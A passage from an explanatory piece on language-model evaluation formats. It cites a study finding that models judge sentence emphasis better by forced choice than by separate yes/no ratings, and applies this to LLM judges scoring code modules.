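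*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) provides evidence from language, using 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in which word was emphasised. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, the emphasis belongs on "senator", not "book". Seventeen models either chose the better sentence in a pair or judged whether each sentence was acceptable on its own. They generally did better with forced choice, and the advantage was clearest in the larger models, so a lack of capacity in small models can't explain it.

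Rounding also can't explain why the separate judgements did worse. Pasternak counted a pair as correct if the model's probabilities leaned more towards "yes" for the good sentence than for the bad one, even if the model would have answered "yes" to both. A coarse scale therefore couldn't have hidden a difference. Pasternak suggests that seeing both sentences makes the criterion clearer, but acknowledges that better wording might have improved the yes-or-no results. If the same holds for code, a finer scale won't recover everything that a forced choice finds.

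Pasternak also questions whether one format has to reveal the true ability. The paper mainly compares asking a model about sentences with measuring the probability it assigns them, and Pasternak argues that these may test different, equally important abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that neither a single success nor a single failure settles whether a model has a capacity. The forced choices in the worked example therefore don't establish that the judge would notice the same flaw in a file shown on its own.

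That limit matters to a developer who asks only for a score. A developer who shows the judge both order modules in separate chats and keeps the higher-rated one would get the right answer on 30 of the 100 pairs, the wrong one on 10 and no help on the other 60. A developer with only the OrderManager version would see a 9 and might reasonably merge it. Shown both versions together, the same judge might have picked the separated design every time.
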